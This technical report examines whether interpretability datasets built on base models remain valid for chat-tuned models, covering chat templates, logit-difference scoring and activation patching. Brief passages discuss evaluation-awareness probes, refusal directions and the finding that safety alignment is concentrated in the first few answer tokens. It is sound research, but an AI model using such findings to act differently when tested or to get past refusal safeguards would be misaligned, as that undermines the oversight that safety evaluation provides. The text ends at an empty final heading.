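# Whether interpretability datasets built on a base model remain valid for its chat-tuned descendant

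## What an interpretability dataset is and what chat tuning does to a model

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output, including which internal parts produce the output and what information they carry. In much of the work on language models, researchers give a model prompts designed to bring out one behavior, record its internal activity, and then change that activity. An interpretability dataset is a collection of prompts, labels, contrasting pairs or running text used to find or test something inside a model. Many of the best-known datasets come from work on base models, which have learned only to predict the next piece of text. The models that people talk to are chat models, which are base models trained further to answer users. Data built on a base model may or may not measure the same thing in its chat descendant, depending on the part of the dataset.

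### One prompt, taken apart

One often reused item is the unfinished sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task as indirect object identification and studied it in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer base model. Its dataset fills 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The version in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has 43 templates and 10,000 examples per data split.

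Before a model processes the sentence, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2 and most of its successors include the space before a word in the word's token, so the right answer is " Mary" and the wrong one is " John". At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, never backwards. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token ("to") into scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

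The usual score for the item compares two of them:

logit difference = logit(" Mary") − logit(" John") = ln [P(" Mary") / P(" John")]

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 examples, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. Roughly half the probability was on tokens other than the two names, which the logit difference does not measure. These figures also depend on the prompts as much as on the model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same GPT-2 small, so the prompts or the scoring rule must account for the gap.

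Activation patching tests what an activation does by replacing it with another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. The corrupted prompt could be "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the answer from " Mary" to " John". If patching in a clean activation moves the logit difference back toward " Mary", that activation was enough to restore the behavior. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run shows whether the activation was needed.

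A circuit is a small set of model components that together produce a behavior on a given task. Wang and colleagues found one of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads register that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a further group copies the remaining name to the output. To check a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with activations from corrupted prompts and see how much of the behavior survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write this as a faithfulness score:

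f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit on its own, and ∅ is an empty circuit, which leaves no part of the model intact. A score of 1 means the circuit does the task as well as the full model.

### Four kinds of dataset

The John-and-Mary item belongs to the simplest kind of dataset, in which each prompt has one scored answer token. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines such a task by its inputs, expected outputs and a metric. Sometimes the metric has to add up the probabilities of several tokens, as with "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is correct.

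Contrasting pairs are inputs that differ in one chosen respect, and that choice determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the John-and-Mary sentence. Replacing the names with new ones while keeping the grammar shows where the model represents the names themselves. Swapping the two names throughout ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") keeps the answer as the second name mentioned, so it shows only where the model represents which name that is. Pairs can also contrast a true statement with a false one. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) pair "The city of Paris is in France." with "The city of Seattle is in France.", making sure the tokens line up.

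A dataset of labelled requests doesn't need answer tokens. Researchers sort prompts into classes, such as harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, and compare the model's mean activations on the two. The difference between the means is the refusal direction, which researchers use to study how models refuse requests.

Researchers pass large amounts of running text, which has no answers or labels, through a model and collect its activations. They train sparse autoencoders or crosscoders on these activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models at once.

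### From base model to chat model

Pretraining uses large amounts of text, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. At each position the model predicts the next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which released the data and checkpoints for every stage of its model, reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues documents. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then drifts through the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Base models handle questions less well than unfinished sentences. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues,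 2023) describes base models that repeat the question or add further questions of their own.

(The word "base" has become less pure than it sounds. Many developers now add a midtraining stage, in which, by the definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), more specialized data joins the general mixture, often including text in instruction format. The 100 billion midtraining tokens of Olmo 3 contain instructions and written-out reasoning, though Ettinger and colleagues stripped the chat markers from the instruction data. The model still only predicts text, but a good deal of that text already consists of answered questions.)

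Post-training is all training after that, and it usually starts with instruction tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text is now a set of instructions with example answers, and the tokens to predict are those of a good answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern, and had hired contractors write the demonstrations. Olmo 3 Instruct used 2.15 million prompts, and other language models wrote many of the answers. Lambert describes instruction tuning as the stage that teaches format and lays the foundation for following instructions. The model also learns the chat template, the fixed markers around user and assistant turns, so a sentence about John and Mary can now be a message that calls for a reply.

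Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses rankings instead of an example answer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The reward is for the whole answer, including its tone, its length and any refusal, with no separate reward for predicting " Mary" at one fixed position. Ouyang and colleagues did mix some pretraining text back in to limit losses on standard benchmarks. People now do less of the ranking. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 260,000 preference prompts, and in many of the pairs the preferred answer was simply the one from a large model and the rejected answer the one from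 a small model. Many recipes now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and some chat models write out long reasoning before they answer.

In this report, a chat model is any model post-trained to answer users, including those that developers label "instruct" or "IT". Most circuit research instead studies models at the end of pretraining, as Tigges and colleagues point out. This is still true of *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which covers the John-and-Mary task in the base versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

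### When a dataset still measures the same thing

This report uses a working checklist of four conditions, which is not a standard in the field. A dataset carries over to a chat model if the behavior occurs in that model (elicitation), the scored answer is one the model gives at that point (scoring), the paired inputs differ only as intended (contrast), and the text resembles what the model processes in use (coverage). The John-and-Mary item could fail any of these conditions.

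Chat tuning could affect elicitation. If the fragment arrives as a user's message, a chat model might ask what the user wants or point out that the sentence is incomplete, instead of completing it. Presenting the fragment as bare text seems to avoid this problem. Rai and colleagues, whose paper shows the prompts as plain sentences, measured 99.2% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 100% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences with this word order. They study a task only in models that can do it. This matters because the denominator of their faithfulness formula is close to zero when the full model does no better than the empty circuit, which makes the score meaningless.

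Scoring can fail even when the model answers correctly. The reply "John gave a drink to Mary." is correct, but its first token is "John". Scoring also fails on a one-word reply, because the natural token at the start of a turn is "Mary", while the dataset looks up " Mary" with a leading space. The logit difference can hide these failures, because it can stay well above zero even when both of the name tokens it compares have almost no probability.

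Chat tuning could also confound the contrast between an item and its corrupted version. A common corrupted version, "When John and Mary went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", brings in a third person, so it has no single right answer. A base model continues with something plausible, whereas a chat model might ask who got the drink. The pair would then differ both in whether a name is repeated and in whether the model answers or asks a question, and patching would pick up the components behind both differences. This is a conjecture about chat models, but patching is known to be sensitive to how it is set up. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or corruption method can change the interpretability result.

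The bare-text version of the item looks weakest on coverage. People rarely send a chat model half a sentence with no turn markers around it, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results support no claim about behavior outside the prompts that produced them. Rewording a prompt can be enough to break a result. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing for example the word order or the number of people, and found a separate circuit for each variant. Each circuit also worked on the other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that different templates activate different circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Neither study compares bare text with a chat wrapper, but adding a wrapper looks like at least as big a change as a new word order. To address a related concern, Du and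 colleagues built an extra set of true and false statements from the post-training data.

For this item, the conditions conflict. Bare text preserves the behavior and the scored token, but it puts the chat model in a situation its users seldom create. Adding the chat wrapper restores the usual situation but may violate the other three conditions.

### A failed dataset or a changed model

Suppose the item's logit difference is near zero in a chat model, or patching the heads that mattered in the base model has no effect. The same null result could occur because the dataset no longer poses the task or because post-training changed the mechanism.

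Accuracy on a single prompt format can be badly misleading. Rai and colleagues recorded 28.6% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on addition prompts like "10 + 50 =". The same model reached 85.0% on "Question: What is the sum of 20 and 40? Answer:" but only 17.2% on "Question: How much is 20 plus 40? Answer:". Its ability to add cannot have changed between prompts. Part of the problem is that Qwen's tokenizer splits most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens, while the task expects a single token. Rai and colleagues therefore limited their arithmetic circuits to Llama. A researcher who saw only the 28.6% figure and a higher score from some base model might well have reported that post-training damages arithmetic.

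Chat tuning can also change a different part of the model from the one the score suggests. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the answers of six base models with those of their post-trained versions, and also tested each model with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its activations. On true and false statements with negation, the probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly and post-training repaired their answers. On telling human from AI-written German texts, the probes again did well, but post-training made the answers worse on average. A dataset scored on answers would record a gained ability in the first case and a lost one in the second, although the information was present in the activations before and after post-training. A chat model's failure to produce " Mary" is therefore weak evidence that it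 no longer represents who received the drink.

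## Chat templates and the format of prompts

Many of the possible problems with the John-and-Mary item come from the text around it. In post-training, a chat model is normally trained on examples inside its chat template, which often includes special tokens reserved for marking turns. A base model has mostly been trained on documents without such a template. A researcher running one dataset on both models has to pick a format, and every option either puts one model at a disadvantage or makes the two hard to compare.

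### One sentence in two formats

The table below shows the sentence split into Llama 3's tokens, first as plain text and then as a user's message in the Llama 3 Instruct template. The table describes the special tokens in words. PyTorch's *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* gives the full template.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens in order | Positions in plain text | Positions in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
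| Start | start-of-text marker | 1 | 1 |
| Opening of the user's turn | header-opening marker, "user", header-closing marker, blank line | none | 2–5 |
| The sentence | "When", " John", " and", " Mary", " went", " to", " the", " store", ",", " John", " gave", " a", " drink", " to" | 2–15 | 6–19 |
| End of the user's turn | end-of-turn marker | none | 20 |
| Opening of the assistant's turn | header-opening marker, "assistant", header-closing marker, blank line | none | 21–24 |

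The four tokens in front of the sentence shift every word four positions later. A patching script that looks for the second "John" at position 11 would instead find the "to" of "went to". This is easy to fix once noticed, but the size of the shift varies between models, partly because some tokenizers add a default system message, a general instruction that comes before the user's turn. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, notes that Qwen3 dropped its default system message and that Qwen has no start-of-text marker.

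The five tokens after the sentence matter more because they change where the model predicts the answer. In plain text, it predicts the answer at the final "to". In the template, its prediction at "to" is what the user would write next, and it predicts the answer at position 24, the blank line after "assistant". Information about John and Mary therefore has to reach that position. Attention only moves information forward, so the template tokens before a message carry none of its content. For this reason, in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) analyze only the template tokens after the message.

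A dataset that collects activations "at the last token" therefore collects something different in each format. *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that, in chat models, activations at the last token of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token group by whether the model will refuse. A researcher who switched from plain text to the template without changing anything else could measure refusal with a dataset meant to measure harmfulness.

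### Markers that the base model has hardly processed

Some chat templates mark turns with ordinary text instead of special tokens. Llama 2 puts the tag `[INST]` before a user's message, and the tokenizer splits it into three ordinary tokens. A base model has already learned vectors for all three from other text. Llama 3's markers are single tokens, each with its own vector, which only becomes useful if the marker occurs in training. PyTorch describes the extra markers as untrained in the Llama 3 base model and recommends a simpler format for that model.

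The model page *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* describes a more extreme case. In the original base model, the weights for the markers that open a header, close a header and end a turn are all zero, so all three enter the model as the same zero vector. The base model therefore receives the wrapper in the table as the words "user" and "assistant", two blank lines and five zero vectors that differ only in position. The repaired version sets each of the three markers to the average of all other tokens, which helps avoid numerical errors in further training but gives the model no information about turns.

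Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a general method for finding tokens like these. In models with separate input and output vectors, the input vector of a token that never occurs in training stays near its small starting value or shrinks toward zero, so an unusually short vector suggests an under-trained token. They test each candidate with repetitive prompts that would make a model give an ordinary token a high probability, and count it as under-trained if its probability stays below 1%. In Llama 3 8B, 556 of 2,540 candidates met this criterion. Such tokens can cause garbled output when they occur in a prompt. Developers usually include unused special tokens deliberately, so that later fine-tuning doesn't require a new tokenizer.

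Land and Bartolo also found that some special tokens that should have been completely untrained seemed to have occurred in training, probably because code and guides about language models quote them. The markers of a popular chat template could get into pretraining text the same way. Researchers therefore need to check whether each base model has processed its template's markers, and the length of the markers' vectors is a quick first check.

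### Plain text, the template, or each model's own format

Giving both models plain text keeps the input the same, so any difference in output must come from the weights. (The tokenizers still need checking. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 base and instruct tokenizers split text by different rules, an error that led the developers to retrain the instruct models.) But some effects of tuning may appear only when the chat model is prompted in its usual chat format. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave 14 models the request "Write a metaphor about time." 50 times each, with and without a chat template. Most answers with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while those without it also used mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. This narrowing is plausibly an effect of post-training, and a plain-text comparison would miss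 much of it.

*LLM DNA* (2025) argues that plain text is the fairer choice. Its method predicts from two models' outputs whether the models are related, and leaving out the chat template raised accuracy by 1–3%. This gain is small compared with the spread in the reported accuracies, about five percentage points either way. More importantly, a format that makes a chat model resemble its base makes their relationship easier to detect. That suits a study of ancestry, but the same format could hide changes from someone studying the effects of post-training.

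Using the template for both models also keeps the input the same, and it puts the chat model in its usual setting. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for the base and instruct versions of LLaDA and Dream, two families of models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Dream's tokenizer also adds the system message "You are a helpful assistant." for both versions. The confound is now in the base model's results. If the chat model does better, it may have gained an ability, or the template may have made the base model do worse.

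A base model's scores can depend heavily on the prompt template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, on five sets of math problems. The model averaged 24.2 with Qwen's own template but only 7.9 with one from DeepSeek's R1 work, and the Qwen2.5-Math models did best with no template. If a chat version scored 30, post-training would seem to have added about 6 points over the base model's score with the Qwen template, but about 22 points over its score with the R1 template. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also found that the choice of template significantly changes the results of the 32B Qwen2.5 base model.

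Giving each model its own format, plain text for the base model and the template for the chat model, lets both behave as they normally do. Of the three options, this does best on elicitation and coverage, and it best suits questions about what each model does in use. But the models then differ in both weights and input, and either could cause a difference in results. Separate formats also complicate any method that matches activations between the models, because the base model predicts its answer at the token "to" and the chat model at a blank line, and nine of the chat model's 24 tokens have no counterpart in the base model's prompt. Choosing text for crosscoders raises the same problem.

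Prompts in the chat model's own format also need the right version of its chat template. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well a probe could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI chat model. With the same model and prompts, the default template gave substantially better separation than two substitutes. The researchers attribute this to the developers having optimized the model for the default, which seems likely, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

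A partly stripped template, such as one that keeps the role names and drops the markers, is probably best treated as one more format with its own effects rather than as a compromise. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It studied models that had become less safe through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, and removed parts of the template while the models responded to harmful requests. The loss of safety was especially clear without the markers for the start of the text and the end of a turn. The effects of removing the role names depended on the model, and no single part of the template fully explained the loss.

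Since every option has drawbacks, some researchers report more than one. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) evaluated 30 models both with and without the chat template. Running a base model and its chat descendant in both formats gives four results, which are the starting point for separating the effect of the format from the effect of tuning.

### Few-shot examples

A fourth way to fix the format is to put solved examples before the test item. The prompt could begin with "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to Anna." and a few similar sentences, then end with the unfinished sentence about John and Mary. The examples show that a single name comes next, without markers or an instruction. This works on base models because pretraining rewards continuing a pattern. Qwen's documentation lists this ability, called in-context learning, among the uses of its base models. The examples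 should also help with scoring, because they prompt the model to give the name as " Mary", with a leading space, rather than as the first word of a reply.

The examples also introduce problems. They add names that compete with John and Mary, and they let the model find the answer another way, by using the position of the right name in each earlier sentence. A circuit found on such prompts may include heads that attend to the examples, which the original dataset would not have picked up. The researcher also has to decide whether to corrupt only the last sentence or the examples too. For requests that a model might refuse, the method nearly defeats its purpose, because examples of refusal or compliance supply the behavior that the dataset is meant to detect.

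Including solved examples in the prompt doesn't settle whether to use the chat template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) gave six models 200 math questions with one solved example in the prompt, and varied only whether the text was wrapped in the template. The template lowered the accuracy of all six models, usually by a lot. Plain text can therefore bring out a skill better than the template while bringing out refusals or a typical chat style less well, and the right format for a chat model may depend on which of these the dataset is about.

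### What base models did with a chat wrapper

In 2024, researchers testing whether base models refuse harmful requests had to find a prompt format that worked for each model. Qwen's chat template worked on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, so they used it for both the base and chat models. Qwen's documentation suggests a different result, since it describes base models as ones that "do not know the predefined chat template", but that page is about Qwen3, a later generation, so it doesn't strictly contradict the test. Trying the template on a base model is still more reliable than relying on the developer's description.

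With Gemma's template, the Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. The researchers got usable answers by renaming the second role from "model" to "assistant" and adding a colon after each role name. They kept the markers that open and close a turn, so the markers alone can't explain the failure, and the text between them made a good deal of the difference. The change may have helped because "Assistant:" commonly introduces a speaker in written dialogue, while "model" on a line of its own doesn't. It also meant that the base and chat versions of Gemma no longer had identical prompts right before the answer.

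For LLaMA 1 7B, the researchers adapted the prompt format of Vicuna, a chat model built on it. Vicuna's format labels the turns in ordinary text and begins with a system prompt describing a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The researchers removed the system prompt for the base model because the description might have taught the model how to act.

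A follow-up test shows how much difference such a description can make. Pythia 12B, a base model whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt added only the labels "User" and "Assistant". Adding Vicuna's system prompt, which doesn't mention refusing, raised this to 100%. Many of these refusals were claims of not understanding or not being able to help, and with only the labels Pythia had often produced nonsense, so the 100% needs careful interpretation. Still, both figures are equally valid measurements of how often the base model refuses, and a researcher comparing it with a chat model would reach very different conclusions about what chat tuning added depending on which figure they used.

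### Instruction data in pretraining

Base models can cope with a chat format partly because developers put instruction data into pretraining. Qwen's developers did so for Qwen2, as they had for earlier Qwen models, and they also had Qwen models write some of the pretraining text. Since late 2022, the web has also contained transcripts of conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots, which end up in pretraining data unless someone filters them out. Pythia's behavior can't come from such transcripts, but the older text it was trained on has plenty of dialogues, interviews and help forums. This seems to be enough for a rough imitation of an assistant, given a strong hint about what to imitate.

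Olmo 3's midtraining mixture is 6.1% instruction data, 8.3% written-out reasoning and 13.9% synthetic questions with answers. More than a quarter of the text therefore resembles what a chat model produces, and this is the last text the model processes before its long-context training. Developers have good reason to add such data. In a comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, a mixture with instruction and reasoning data averaged 50.7 on base-model benchmarks, against 48.8 without, and did better in every category. Even small amounts may affect how a model responds to instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites studies in which about 1% of instruction data clearly reduced the instruction tuning that a model needed later. In *UltraBERT* (2026), 2.5% was enough for an encoder, a model that fills in masked words, to follow some instructions without tuning or examples.

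A base model can learn to answer questions without learning the chat template's markers. Ettinger and colleagues tested this in short trial runs on instruction data. When they kept the special chat tokens, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. When they wrote the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The model could still do arithmetic, but it had begun to emit the special tokens in its output, which mostly kept the scoring program from finding the answers. The developers attributed the problem to introducing tokens that had not occurred in pretraining, so they left the markers out and separated the messages with blank lines. For a base model that learned to answer this way, a plain question-and-answer layout is likely to be a fairer test than the official template.

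*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that all the Qwen2.5 base models it tested readily serve as chat models without any template. It suggests that the math versions, whose pretraining data included question-answer pairs, were trained on each question and its answer as one continuous text. That would explain why they do best with no template, but the researchers could not inspect the data to confirm it.

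*FineInstructions* (2026) converts web documents into instructions with answers, labels them "Instruction" and "Answer", and pretrains 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on up to about 300 billion tokens in this format. These models have trained on more instructions than many chat models, but they are still base models by the usual definition. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025), for instance, applies the term to any model without post-training and counts midtraining as part of pretraining.

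Some base models are already closer to chat models than others, which affects what a successful transfer means. A dataset that gives the same result in Qwen2.5 and its chat version has transferred between fairly similar models, because the base model could already answer users. GPT-2, on which many circuit datasets were built, had no comparable instruction data in its training and differs much more from a current chat model. When a base model's pretraining included some instruction data, comparing it with its chat version also understates the effect of such data.

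## How tuning changes the next token that a dataset scores

Whatever the format, a researcher using a dataset with scored answers compares a correct token with an incorrect one at a single final position. Post-training often changes what the model writes there. The usual score, the logit difference, can miss most of this change because it uses only the logits of those two tokens.

### What the logit difference leaves out

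The logit difference between " Mary" and " John" is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls the log-odds between the two names. A model turns each logit into a probability by taking its exponential and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for both names, so it cancels in the ratio.

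This cancellation is a large part of the metric's appeal. The final logits are roughly a sum of contributions from the model's components. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1 always adds 1 to the score in favor of " Mary", while its effect on the probability of " Mary" depends on the starting logits. But components that make any name more likely raise both logits together, so they don't change the score.

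The following numbers are invented to show what this can mean for a chat model.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of " Mary" | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Probability of " John" | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Probability of all other tokens | 0.25 | 0.976 |
| Ratio of " Mary" to " John" | 14 | 5 |
| Logit difference | ln 14 = 2.64 | ln 5 = 1.61 |

In the chat model, most of the probability has moved to an opening such as "The", as in "The drink went to Mary." The chat model would write one of the two names at this position only 2.4% of the time, so the metric now measures a preference between two tokens that the model rarely produces. The score is still clearly positive, and a researcher who looked only at the score might report a somewhat weaker version of the same behavior.

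The problem gets worse with patching. Suppose that patching some component in this chat model raises the logits of both names by 3. The logit difference stays at 1.61, but the probability of " Mary" rises from 2% to about 28%. The logit difference correctly shows that the component doesn't affect which name the model prefers, but it misses the component's large effect on whether the model answers with a name right away, which is what tuning mainly changed in this example.

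Metrics also disagree in real experiments, even on a base model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* patched GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference most, but they advise computing several metrics and checking the two answers separately, since the difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell.

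*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities for a chat version of OLMo. Probabilities show how the answer tokens rank against the rest of the vocabulary and allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales. But the probabilities have to cover the whole vocabulary. Many evaluations rescale them so that the answer options add up to 1, and *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) still uses this as one of its ways to read a model's choice. In the invented example, rescaling gives " Mary" 93% in the base model and 83% in the chat model, which hides the same change.

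### Where the answer goes

When a chat-tuned model doesn't start with the answer, it most often starts with an opening phrase. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) measures the first word-like token of answers to grade-school math problems, skipping any initial whitespace or control markers. This token is usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To". The chat version of Gemma 4 31B puts an average of 99.5% of the probability on its top choice for this token, while the base model spreads its probability much more evenly.

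Kim and No also forced each model to start with less likely tokens. Starting with the 20th most likely token hardly changed the chat model's accuracy, which went from 96.66% to 96.63%, but it lowered the base model's from 70.01% to 55.30%. The chat model's strong preference at this position is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will solve the problem, and a dataset that scores the first token would mostly measure a stylistic habit.

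With multiple-choice questions, a researcher can check whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matches the letter in the written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this in *My Answer is C* with six chat models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They told the models to reply with only a single letter, but in Llama 2 7B Chat the two letters differed on 51.4% of questions. That model's accuracy was 41.0% based on its written answers and 34.9% based on its first tokens. The mismatch was 13.2% in the 70B version and about 10% in one version of Mistral 7B, so results from one chat model may not hold for another.

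These models are old, but the two causes of such mismatches are general. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a top token that isn't an answer option from one that only looks like an option. In "A possible answer could be C", the first token is "A" but the answer is C. They then began the model's reply with a fixed phrase ending in "my answer is:". This raised the MMLU score of Gemma 2 9B's chat version from 33.9% to 72.1%, and its score on a set of science questions from 31.8% to 98.3%. A researcher who compared the lower scores with a base model's would have concluded that tuning destroyed much of the model's knowledge. One of the eight models already tended to answer with a letter, and its average gain was under 2 points.

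Tuning can also move probability toward the answer. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) finds that, on question-answering prompts, the base version of Llama 3 8B tends to favor filler words such as "the" and "a", and fine-tuning usually makes these less likely and relevant words more likely. The direction of the shift probably depends on the style of the training answers. A model tuned on short answers learns to start with the answer, while one tuned on conversation learns to start with a sentence.

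If a chat model restates the question, the answer appears a predictable number of tokens later. In the reply "John gave a drink to Mary.", the name is the sixth token. A researcher could score it there, but by then the context contains two copies of "John gave a drink to", and the model has already begun a sentence that needs a recipient next. Heads that match repeated text might become active even though they had no role in the original item, so the model might produce the same answer with a different circuit.

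Formatting causes smaller shifts that can still make a single-token lookup fail. A reply with the name in bold starts with asterisks, and the name follows them without a space. A numbered list starts with "1". Capitalization matters too, because "TRUE", "True" and "true" have different tokens. Du and colleagues score true and false statements by the log ratio of "TRUE" to "FALSE", and they put four solved examples before each statement, which makes the capitalized words likely in both models.

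*Mind the Gap* (2025) scored multiple-choice answers in two ways, using the token for the letter alone and the token for a space plus the letter. Including the space improved accuracy in every model tested, usually by a statistically significant amount, and made one model's confidence scores four times as reliable. Researchers who chose the token for a base model therefore need to choose it again for the chat model, or at least add up the probabilities of the plausible forms of each answer.

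The answer is farthest from the question when the model writes a long response or reasons in text first. A reasoning model may write a special marker and then hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers. The first token therefore gives little information about the result, and the position of the final answer varies from run to run. Scoring the final answer where it appears restores a large logit difference, but the reasoning before it often already contains the answer. Patching at that point would probably find the components that copy the conclusion from earlier text, while the computation that produced it would be spread over many earlier positions. In its reasoning condition, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* extracts the choice from the finished text, which is a fair measure of behavior but gives no single position to patch.

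### Comparing the two models token by token

Lin and colleagues had chat models answer 1,000 requests, then checked at each position in the answers whether the base model, given the same preceding text, would have chosen the same next token. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, including greetings, thanks, words such as "However" and "Remember", list starters, and parts of apologies and refusals. In one answer about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's size were also the base model's first choice. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could continue with the right answer. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches a style and that most of the knowledge comes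 from pretraining.

This result describes agreement between the two models after the chat model has written everything up to that point. When a dataset built on a base model scores only one token, that token is usually the first of the answer, with none of the chat model's text before it. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differ most in early positions and become more alike as the answer continues, so an average over whole answers is weak evidence of agreement on the first token.

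Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found the same concentration with a different measure and different text. They used KL divergence, which for the chat model's distribution P and the base model's distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × ln [P(token) / Q(token)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the invented example it is at least 1.25, even if all tokens except the two names are grouped into one, so it would show the change that the logit difference misses. Qi and colleagues computed the divergence at each position of 330 harmful answers written by another model. In the Llama 2 and Gemma 7B pairs, it was far higher in the first few tokens than later. One reason they give is that people who write example refusals start with the refusal, so training rarely covers cases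 where a harmful answer has already begun.

Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues studied models from 2023 and early 2024. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a Qwen team, covers reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It compared the base version of Qwen2.5 32B with two models trained from it, using solutions that those two models wrote to competition math problems. The next-token distributions of the base and trained models were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for the other. The differences were again largest at the start, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

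A supervised version of the same base model differed at many more positions and throughout the answer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also reports lower KL divergence from the original model after reinforcement learning than after supervised tuning. Chat models usually go through instruction tuning first, so the figures of 83% and 98% probably overstate how much of a typical chat model's output stays the same.

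How much tuning's effect concentrates in the first few tokens also depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the staging of preference training and measured how strongly the tuned models suppressed unsafe answers at each position. The average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. A researcher who skips the first few tokens therefore can't assume that tuning barely affected the rest.

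### Less variety in the output

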